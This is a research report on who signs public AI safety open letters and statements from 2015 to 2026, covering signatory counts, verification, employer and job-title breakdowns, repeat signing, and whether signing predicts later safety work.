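# Who Signs Public AI Safety Statements, and Whether Signing Predicts Later Contribution

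## The statements, and what counts as contributing

Public statements on AI safety are short, signed texts about the risks of artificial intelligence, such as open letters, declarations, petitions and lists of principles. Since 2015, researchers, company executives, laboratory employees, politicians and members of the public have signed them. Signatories have requested measures ranging from more research to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. AI safety covers the technical work of keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, and the policy work that supports it.

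Signing a statement usually takes a minute or two, so it is an open question whether signing predicts anything about what a person will do next. The evidence, which varies a good deal in strength, comes from the lists of signatories, the later careers of public figures, and research on petitions in other fields.

In this report, a statement is any public text on AI safety that collects names, and a signatory is a person whose name, or verified anonymous entry, is on the list. Organisations that endorse a text are not signatories. Some prominent letters about AI fall outside this definition. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes one from July 2026 in which 235 companies defended openly released models against possible restrictions. It is excluded because the signatories were companies and because they were resisting limits that others wanted on safety grounds.

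### What people signed

The first statement in the series was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it on 11 January 2015. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, and did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything. The early signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

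In 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. CSER, whose researchers helped develop them, credited the Future of Life Institute with leading the work. Under one principle, developers must keep strict control over systems that can improve or copy themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a more specific request than earlier statements. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that proposed no policy: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear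 war. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern and to show how many shared it. Someone could sign the second statement while thinking the first unworkable, so the two signatures are not equivalent evidence of what a person believes.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was different because its signatories were current and former employees making demands of AI companies. They wanted companies to end agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risk, provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

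Two calls to governments followed in 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere, but did not endorse any particular prohibition. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work was safe and controllable, and strong public support.

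*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much broader than its predecessors. A coalition of faith groups, unions and political organisations ratified its 33 principles in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). They include off-switches for powerful systems, but also child protection, data rights and liability for companies. Someone may endorse the declaration mainly out of concern for children or jobs, so endorsing it is a weaker sign of interest in AI safety research than signing the 2015 letter.

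The latest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of the leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

The table gives one count for each statement, the latest with a usable date where there is one.

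| Statement | Release | Organiser | Request | Who could sign | Names, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI | No stated restriction | Future of Life Institute: 11,251 (September 2026) |
| Asilomar AI Principles | 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Support for 23 principles | Anyone, by online form | Future of Life Institute: 3,542, of whom 1,200 AI or robotics researchers (undated) |
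| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Anyone | Future of Life Institute: 31,810 (August 2026) |
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing extinction risk | AI scientists and other notable figures | Names shown without a running total |
| Right to Warn | 4 June 2024 | Current and former employees | Four commitments by AI companies | Current and former employees of such companies | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: 13, plus 3 outside endorsers (June 2024) |
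| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 22 September 2025 | Three research and policy centres | International agreement on prohibitions by end of 2026 | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: over 300 people, over 90 organisations (July 2026) |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Conditional ban on superintelligence | Anyone | Future of Life Institute: 71,390 (July 2026); a higher figure also exists |
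| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 March 2026 | Future of Life Institute, with a coalition | Support for 33 principles | Organisations and prominent individuals | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*: 908 people, 313 organisations (later in 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Employees, with help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | Willison: 1,324 (2 August 2026) |

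### Totals and dates

Most of these lists stayed open after release, so a total means little without its date. The 2015 letter had just over 70 signatories on the first day, by CSER's count. An editor's note to the magazine reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), put the number at nearly 7,000. The first 70 or so were AI scientists and safety researchers, and they are now less than 1% of the 11,251 signatories. A study of what they did next would therefore cover a very different population from a study of the full list.

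The pause letter is the most confusing case. IET, the engineering institution, reported over 1,300 names at launch. The Future of Life Institute's counter stood at 33,705 on 23 February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, but at 31,810 in August, a fall of almost 1,900. Removing false or duplicate entries could explain the drop, and the Institute filters for both.

Published accounts have also credited the pause letter with nearly 35,000 signatures and with over 50,000. The lower figure roughly matches the February counter. The higher one probably belongs to the Statement on Superintelligence, another text by the same organiser, for which the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures in autumn 2025.

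Sources also disagree on how many people signed that statement. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the day of release, while the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 the same day. By mid-2026 the statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's main site showed 134,015. Because these two totals conflict, we can safely claim only "more than 70,000" signatures.

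*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026), and 1,324 on 2 August. A programmer who copied the list on the first day found 867 named entries and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Outsiders therefore cannot trace the later work of nearly a quarter of these first-day signatories, and the same is true of six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter.

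Release dates need similar care. The Institute's website dates the 2015 letter 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the Institute announced it. The website dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, although Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date that Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, signed. It also dates the Statement on Superintelligence a month before newspapers reported its release. These discrepancies matter when comparing what people did before and after signing. Using the October 2015 date, for example, would count nine months of activity after the letter's release as activity before it.

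### Active contribution

Active contribution is work that costs time, money or career risk. Safety research counts, as does a job in safety or policy, testimony to a legislature, organising, whistleblowing or a substantial donation. Because the costs vary so widely, contributions should be graded:

- Excluded: signing another statement, or adding a comment to a signature.
- Low cost: a few days of work, such as preparing and giving testimony.
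- Medium cost: months of work alongside another job, such as a safety paper or a campaign, or a donation large enough for the giver to feel.
- High cost: moving to a safety or policy job, or whistleblowing at the risk of pay, shares or legal action.

Signing another statement does not count as contributing, because counting it would make the result circular. People who sign one statement tend to hold views that would lead them to sign the next, and a second signature does not show whether they act on those views.

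The rule that signing does not itself count as contributing is awkward for laboratory employees. The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. Signing it carried a career risk that a member of the public did not take by signing the pause letter. Their signatures are still excluded because the aim is to test whether signing predicts later contribution. Drafting the letter or recruiting colleagues to sign it would count as organising.

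The grades measure how much a person gave up to make a contribution, not how valuable the contribution was. A rich donor can fund dozens of research projects without giving up much, and a researcher can leave a good job for safety work that leads nowhere. How much someone gave up is the better guide to their commitment, which people usually hope to infer from a signature.

Prior involvement is active contribution made before signing. Several early signatories of the 2015 letter were already heavily involved. CSER described Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser as AI safety researchers at the time they signed. Their continued work in the field is not evidence that the letter influenced them. They illustrate selection, in which people who sign already differ from those who don't, so later differences need not be due to signing.

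### Three questions about signatories

The simplest claim is predictive. It holds that signatories contribute more in later years than people who did not sign, whatever the reason. If it is true, a list of signatories is useful for finding likely researchers, advocates or witnesses, even if signing changes nobody.

It is harder to establish whether signatories contribute more than non-signatories with the same prior involvement. This requires comparing the two groups separately among people who already worked on safety and among newcomers. If the gap in contributions disappears, the signature added no information beyond the person's prior record.

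The causal claim is that signing itself makes a person contribute more or less than they otherwise would. Someone might take on further work because they have made a public commitment, or might feel they have done their share and stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 signatories take a safety job within five years, against 5 of every 100 non-signatories. The gap is 25. Suppose also that 28 of the 30 would have taken such a job without signing. Then

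observed gap (25) = effect of signing (30 − 28 = 2) + selection (28 − 5 = 23).

In this example, signatories are much more likely than non-signatories to take a safety job, but signing itself accounts for very little of the difference. If 27 of every 100 non-signatories with the same prior involvement took a safety job, the gap would fall to 3, which is still larger than the true effect of 2. The extra 1 comes from differences that prior involvement does not capture, such as a growing worry about AI that led a person first to sign and then to change jobs. In real cases, nobody can observe how many signatories would have taken a safety job without signing (28 of every 100 in this example), because the same person cannot both sign and not sign.

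Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, signed the 2015 letter, and on 15 January, four days after its release, he announced $10 million for safety research grants. An observer who had predicted a contribution from his signature would have been right. But CSER already listed Musk as an adviser, and he had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, before the letter came out, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Testing whether his signature added anything to that evidence would mean comparing him with other very rich people who had advised such a centre and attended such a conference but had not signed. There are too few such people to show whether Musk's gift was unusual.

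Four days is a short time for a signature to lead to a gift of that size, and Musk said he both signed and donated because he thought AI safety was important and wanted to support research on it. Most likely, that conviction led to both acts. The letter may still have influenced where the money went, since Stop Killer Robots described the grants as a way of implementing the letter's call. That influence would have come from the text and the people who organised it, and could have reached Musk even if he hadn't signed.

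## How a list of signatories is put together

Organisers usually draft a text, show it privately to people they hope will sign, publish it with a first set of names and then collect more. Their choices at each stage affect who is on the list, and so how much anyone can learn from it about the signatories.

### Drafting and private circulation

Most signatories don't help write the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories found out about the letter only when asked to sign. For measuring contribution, work on a statement counts as organising, so Bengio had arguably made a small contribution before the letter came out, unlike someone who only filled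 in the form.

The people whose research a letter cites are another separate group, and being cited does not mean they support its request. Four AI experts expressed concern after the pause letter cited their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Once the text is ready, organisers invite people to sign it. Those who agree before publication are early invited signatories. The organisers presumably pick people who are well known, easy to reach or likely to agree. If early invited signatories later contribute more than people who sign after publication, part of the reason may be that the organisers invited people who were already likely to contribute.

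*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, spread from colleague to colleague. Shortly before its release, Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question* summarised a Bloomberg article saying that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the text. It had also reached Google DeepMind, though it was still unclear how many people there would sign. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reported that the statement had signatories at nearly a dozen firms by the day of release.

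About 86% of the people who had signed that statement by 2 August did so on the first day. A week after its release, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) still gave the number of signatories as "more than 1,300" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The pause letter launched with about 1,300 names, which make up only about 4% of the 31,810 on its list in August 2026. Its list therefore consists overwhelmingly of people who signed through a public form, while most people on the employees' list heard about the text at work or signed within hours of its release.

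It is often hard to tell afterwards who signed before publication and who signed after. Entries on *Pacing the Frontier* give a name, an employer and sometimes a job title, but no date of signing. Researchers studying early signatories need a copy of the list from the day of release, and even that will include people who signed in the first few hours after publication.

### Wording and breadth

Organisers also influence who signs by how much they ask for. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people invited would accept any given demand, that their views on the demands are unrelated, and that they sign only if they accept every demand. A letter with one demand would then get 80 signatures per 100 invitations, while a letter with seven would get about 21 (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The drop is smaller in practice because views overlap (someone who wants a pause probably also wants more oversight)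 and people often sign texts they only partly agree with. But each extra demand still gives some people a reason to decline.

The pause letter contained seven requests, counting the six-month halt and the six other governance measures noted by the Future of Life Institute. The Statement on AI Risk contained no policy demands. Its signatories included the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

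The difference in wording probably explains much of this, because a halt would have interrupted their companies' main work and the one-sentence statement committed them to nothing specific. But the two texts also had different organisers and came out two months apart, with public argument about AI risk in between. So we cannot tell whether the same three men would have signed a milder letter from the Future of Life Institute in March.

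The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* found a middle course by requesting only the tools to slow AI development, for use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who supports the statement, identified three choices of wording that made it easier to sign:

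- It separates preparing to intervene from intervening now.
- It uses the word "pace" in place of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown".
- It does not spell out how severe the threat might be.

As a result, people with quite different views could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that a plan for doing so was needed. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Recording both men only as signatories would leave out the fact that only Gao was calling for a slowdown.

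Broad wording thus produces a longer and more varied list but makes each signature less informative. A demanding text probably attracts people with stronger convictions, who may also be more likely to contribute later. Even they may agree with only part of the text. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some signatories of the pause letter did not fully agree with it.

### False names and verification

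Many organisers let people sign through an online form after publication, and then have to check that the names are real. The Future of Life Institute fell behind on these checks in March 2023, when someone shared its pause letter on social media before the press embargo ended and people began adding false names.

According to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Altman and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates both appeared at the top of the list during the embargo. Altman's name was especially surprising because he would have been calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the Institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo ended, Altman's name nevertheless appeared again near the top of the list, where the rapper Ja Rule also seemed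 to have signed.

The Institute then stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up, but it kept collecting them. On 31 March it said that it had improved its process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. It did not say this about the names further down. Several people who worked in AI had already told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the list, although some of the best-known names were real, including Elon Musk's, which a Reuters reporter confirmed.

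The Future of Life Institute now says on its page for the 2015 letter that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a member of its vetting team. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared that they signed.

When the Center for AI Safety launched the Statement on AI Risk, it said it had verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. But it tells people who use the online form only that it "may" verify their email address or contact them to confirm their identity, so later signatures may not all have been verified.

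These checks differ in strength. Email confirmation shows that someone controls an address, which is good evidence of identity if the address belongs to a university department and poor evidence if anyone could have created it. Direct contact is stronger evidence, but outsiders have to trust the organiser that it happened. A public declaration is the only one of the three that outsiders can check for themselves.

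Employee statements also require checking that each signatory works for the company they name. A reply from a company email address would normally confirm this, but it would also leave a record on the employer's systems, which could deter the people who most fear retaliation.

False entries for famous people tend to be discovered quickly, because the people themselves or journalists object, but a false entry for an unknown engineer could stay on a list for years. Anyone tracing later careers from a long public list should therefore confirm that the people in the sample really signed. Limiting the sample to people who have publicly said they signed would make it more reliable, but would also over-represent people who were already outspoken.

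### Anonymous signatories

Some organisers let people sign without publishing their names. In the strongest version, the organiser knows who the person is and has checked their employment, but publishes only an entry such as "Anonymous — Meta". This protects the signatory's job and still lets readers count how many people at each company signed.

A signatory's real name may be missing because the organisers chose not to display it. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" appears under that pseudonym on *Pacing the Frontier*. According to thezvi, he said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to display the pseudonym.

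Outsiders cannot link an entry to papers, jobs or testimony without a name, so some letters make this tracing impossible. In late 2025, for example, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees signed an open letter warning about the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Readers can tell roughly how many employees objected, but not what any of them did next.

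When some entries on a list are anonymous, the rate found by tracing the named signatories applies to the whole list only if the anonymous ones behaved similarly. The first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named and 267 anonymous entries. Suppose that 10% of the named signatories, or 87 people, later took a new job in safety or policy. The rate for the whole list would be about 8% (87 of 1,134) if none of the anonymous signatories did so, and about 31% (354 of 1,134) if all of them did.

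Neither extreme is realistic, but there is no good reason to assume that both groups have the same rate. People who hide their names may have more to lose and so be less willing to take further risks. Or they may be planning to raise concerns inside the company and want to avoid attention until then. The organisers could reduce the uncertainty by surveying anonymous signatories and publishing only totals, if they had kept contact details and the signatories agreed.

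### The order of names

Few readers look through a thousand entries, so the names at the top disproportionately affect how people see a list. The *Pacing the Frontier* site at one point showed 20 of its 1,171 signatories until the visitor clicked for more. Those 20 were mostly executives, company founders and prominent researchers, starting with John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In the first-day copy of the list, the anonymous entries begin after several hundred named ones.

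This order makes the list more persuasive, and the names at the top may have been checked more carefully. But it also makes the top of the list a poor sample of the whole. Three of the first 20 people listed (15%) worked at Meta, compared with 62 of the 1,134 first-day signatories (about 5%). Senior people also have more opportunities to fund research, testify or start organisations, and their later actions are easier to find. A study based on the top names would probably overstate how much the average signatory went on to do.

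### People missing from the list

A list of signatories includes only the people who agreed to sign. If a statement launches with 70 names, the organisers might have approached 75 people or 700, which would imply very different levels of support in the field. The people who refused would make a particularly useful comparison group, since the organisers considered them worth asking too. A researcher would need the organisers' invitation records to identify them.

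An absence alone doesn't show why someone didn't sign. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety noted that leaders from Meta had not signed the Statement on AI Risk, but did not say whether it had asked them. thezvi remarked that xAI, Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing from *Pacing the Frontier*. xAI's staff may have refused to sign, or the text may never have circulated there.

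The same problem affects the much larger group of employees who did not sign. thezvi quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The true share was probably a little lower, because the signatories counted for DeepMind included people from other parts of Google. Not everyone else had declined to sign. Some disagreed with the text, some agreed but preferred not to sign, and some had never seen it. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on more senior staff, so many junior employees may never have seen it.

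Finally, some people sign without appearing on the list. The Statement on AI Risk was for AI scientists and other notable figures, so its organiser had to judge who was notable enough to display. Delays in checking signatures can also keep names off a list. On 31 March 2023, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on the pause letter, while the Future of Life Institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors in an FAQ of the same date. Unless many people held both positions, that is at least 1,500 more signatories than Reuters reported. The Institute was holding back names around that time, but it may also have updated the FAQ's figures later. Anyone who copied the public list that week and treated everyone else as a non-signatory would have misclassified the people still waiting for checks.

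## Who signs: employer, profession, seniority and repeat signing

People who sign AI safety statements differ widely in employer, profession and politics. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, allows the most detailed count because every entry, including the anonymous ones, gives an employer.

### Employers

The 28 July 2026 copy of that list has 1,134 entries, of which 533 are from employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The other 18 signatories worked at smaller organisations, such as Thinking Machines and Mistral, or at large companies where hardly anyone signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

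These shares of the list don't show how common signing was at each company, because the companies differ in size. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made the 4% estimate that thezvi quoted. That evening, he also calculated a separate rate for each of the three largest groups, and by then about 40 more of their employees had signed. He did not give a rate for Meta.

| Employer | Entries in the 28 July copy | Share of all entries | Entries in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Signature rate |
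|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – | – | – |

An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to have signed as an OpenAI employee, and five times as likely as a Google employee. OpenAI still had more than half as many signatures as Anthropic because it has nearly twice as many employees. If the rate had been the same at all three companies, Anthropic would have supplied about 230 of the 1,095 signatures that Trask counted, instead of 546. Existing professional ties to AI safety may explain part of the difference. Each company's share of the signatures is useful for describing the signatories, but comparing how common support was inside each company requires the signing rates.

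The employee counts are the weakest part of these rates. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, so they include some people who have left without updating their profile and omit staff who don't have one. They also include sales and office staff alongside researchers and engineers. Google's rate is the least reliable, because the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud.

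The signature counts have smaller problems. Trask got them by searching the statement's website for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in signatories' comments. And not everyone on the list is an employee, since Ben Buchanan, for example, signed as a consultant to Anthropic.

Even so, Anthropic's lead is too large for these errors to explain. Its rate would fall to OpenAI's only if it had about 16,300 employees, nearly three times the LinkedIn figure. The order of OpenAI and DeepMind is less certain. If DeepMind had about 6,000 employees and all 199 Google signatories worked there, its rate would equal OpenAI's. If many of them worked elsewhere in Google, DeepMind's rate would be below 1.9%.

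### Job titles and seniority

Job titles were optional, and 383 of the 867 named signatories left theirs out. The breakdown below covers the other 484, grouped by the title they gave.

| Stated role | Named signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 383 | 44% |
| "Member of technical staff", with no mention of safety | 258 | 30% |
| Other research, engineering or security role | 139 | 16% |
| Safety, alignment, interpretability or preparedness | 40 | 5% |
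| Operations, product, recruiting, design or legal | 18 | 2% |
| Executive | 15 | 2% |
| Sales | 9 | 1% |
| Other | 5 | 1% |

Alignment is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and preparedness teams test models for dangerous capabilities. Some titles, such as product manager for safety at OpenAI, fit more than one row, so the smaller numbers could be off by a few.

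Of the 484 people who gave a role, 397 (82%) had a technical job, typically as a researcher or engineer, with no stated connection to safety. Only 27 (6%) worked in sales, operations and similar roles, although companies employ many kinds of non-technical staff.

The figure of 40 safety workers is certainly too low, because "member of technical staff" is a general title that Anthropic and OpenAI give to people who do very different work. The 2026 list also lacks details that some signers gave on an earlier one. On Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, from 2025, Jonathan Richens described himself as a research scientist in AGI safety at Google DeepMind and Dan Mossing as OpenAI's lead for mechanistic interpretability. On the 2026 list, Richens is only a research scientist at Google, and Mossing appears under Anthropic with no title. Joshua Achiam, whom thezvi identifies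 as OpenAI's former head of mission alignment, gave no title either.

Of the 226 people whose titles describe their work specifically, 40 (18%) worked on safety. If the same share held for all 867 named signatories, about 150 would be safety workers. The actual share may be lower, because people on safety teams might be especially likely to mention their team when signing a statement about AI risk. A range of 40 to 150 is reasonable, but the list alone can't narrow it.

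Comparing companies by job title is riskier still. At least nine of Meta's 62 entries mention safety, alignment, interpretability, preparedness or risk evaluation, compared with a handful of Anthropic's 533. The difference is much more likely to reflect how people at the two companies describe their jobs than a shortage of safety researchers at Anthropic. A study of later contribution that relied on job titles would therefore mistake many established safety researchers for newcomers.

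Titles are also a poor guide to seniority. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, signed as a "member of technical staff", as did hundreds of less well-known people. The 15 executives in the table are therefore only the signatories whose titles made their rank obvious.

Nevertheless, senior leaders at several companies signed. Anthropic's signatories included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. thezvi concluded that far more than 4% of the biggest names at the leading laboratories had signed. This is probably right, but it depends on who counts as a big name. Among the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, only Amodei was on the first-day list.

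### Scientists, politicians and celebrities

The other statements drew signers from wider circles, and the two from 2023 attracted different people. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter but not the Statement on AI Risk. Several people who had not signed the pause letter signed the later statement, including the three laboratory heads, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google.

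Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both, so the signatories differed mainly in who came from industry. The Statement on AI Risk also had prominent supporters from outside technology. Meyer named the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

Meta employees were missing from the Statement on AI Risk, as TIME noted then. Three years later, 62 Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. A company's absence from one statement is therefore a poor guide to whether its staff will sign a later one, especially when the wording changes and the company hires new people in between.

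An even wider range of researchers had accepted the Asilomar principles of 2017. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, laboratory leaders and researchers agreed to them, including Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence. Support for such general principles is therefore weak evidence that someone is worried about extinction.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban, drew the most politically varied group:

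- **Scientists:** Bengio, Hinton and Russell.
- **The American right:** Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.
- **The American left and centre-left:** Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the Democratic congressman Don Beyer.
- **Clergy:** Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.
- **Entertainers:** the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am.

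None of the three laboratory heads who signed the Statement on AI Risk signed this one, which had support on both the left and the right and would restrict the companies they run.

These names show that the prominent signatories were a broad coalition, but they are a tiny part of a list of more than 70,000. Most signatories are members of the public, and we can infer little about their politics or professions from the famous names. A statement can have equal numbers of famous supporters from the left and right even if nearly all its other signatories come from one side.

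### Countries

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had the most international list of signatories, which suits a text addressed to governments. Its initial signatories included Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Others worked in Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania, and two were serving members of the Swedish and European parliaments.

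By contrast, four American companies account for 98% of the entries on *Pacing the Frontier*. Not all of their employees are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and one Anthropic employee began his comment on the statement with "As a foreign national". The list doesn't include nationalities or places of work, so we can't tell from it how international the signatories were. But very few of them worked for non-American companies, which is a serious gap for a proposal that depends on international cooperation.

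### How economists have measured repeat signing

Someone who signs several statements probably holds more settled views than someone who signs one. The best model for counting repeat signers comes from economics. *Economist Petitions* (2010), by David Hedengren, Daniel Klein and Carrie Milton, covers 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people, or about 1.8 signatures per person.

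They judged that 15 of the petitions would increase economic liberty, such as those against trade barriers, and that 13 would reduce it, such as those for a higher minimum wage. They put the other 7 in a third group. They then counted how many petitions of each kind each person had signed and compared the results by university, state and gender.

Almost no economists repeatedly signed petitions on both sides. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers reported that 589 economists had signed at least three petitions for more liberty and 230 at least three for less, but only one had done both. If signing for one side were unrelated to signing for the other, we would expect about 23 such people among the 5,884 who signed petitions of either kind (589 × 230 ÷ 5,884 ≈ 23). We would expect even more because some people sign many petitions of every sort.

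The result depends partly on the categories the researchers chose, and many economists would dispute that a minimum wage reduces liberty. The researchers wrote that they had sorted the petitions without such a result in mind. Organisers probably also approached economists they expected to agree, which would reduce crossover even among people with mixed views, but a gap this large would be hard to produce through invitations alone.

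In *Divided We Stand?*, Beyer and Pühringer (2022) treated economists who signed petitions as a social network. A researcher could do something similar for AI by linking any two people who signed the same statement. The links would show which groups tend to sign together, and the researcher wouldn't first have to decide which statements are on the same side.

Nearly all AI safety statements call for more caution, but they differ in how much they ask for. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, publicly criticised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 but signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later. His choices make sense if he supports preparing to slow AI development but objects to a ban. A count that treated all AI safety statements as interchangeable would not show this distinction.

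### Repeat signing on AI statements

The comparisons below count people under four rules:

- Choose the names from the earlier statement before checking the later one.
- Match people by full name, allowing for a change of employer.
- Count each person once, and count anonymous entries as no match.
- Use the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July 2026, so people who signed it later count as missing.

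Forty of the initial signatories of the 2025 Red Lines statement worked at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft or Thinking Machines at the time. Of these, 23 (58%) also signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day: 12 of the 26 from Google, 6 of the 8 from Anthropic, all 4 from OpenAI and the only one from Thinking Machines. The one Microsoft employee did not sign it that day.

About 4% of all employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed on the first day, so the earlier signatories were roughly 14 times as likely to sign as employees in general. The 58% rate for earlier signatories is a minimum, because some of the other 17 may have left the industry, signed anonymously or signed in the following days.

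Repeat signing surely reflects stable views in part. But people who had signed one statement were easy to find and likely to agree, so the organisers of the next one, or colleagues passing it around, may have approached them first. We can't tell from the numbers how much each explanation contributes, but they do show that adding up the totals of several statements would count many people more than once.

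Three of the seven named employee signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter (Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler) appear on the 2026 list. The other four may not have been eligible, since the 2026 statement was open only to people currently working at frontier AI companies, and most of the seven had already left the company they were writing about by 2024.

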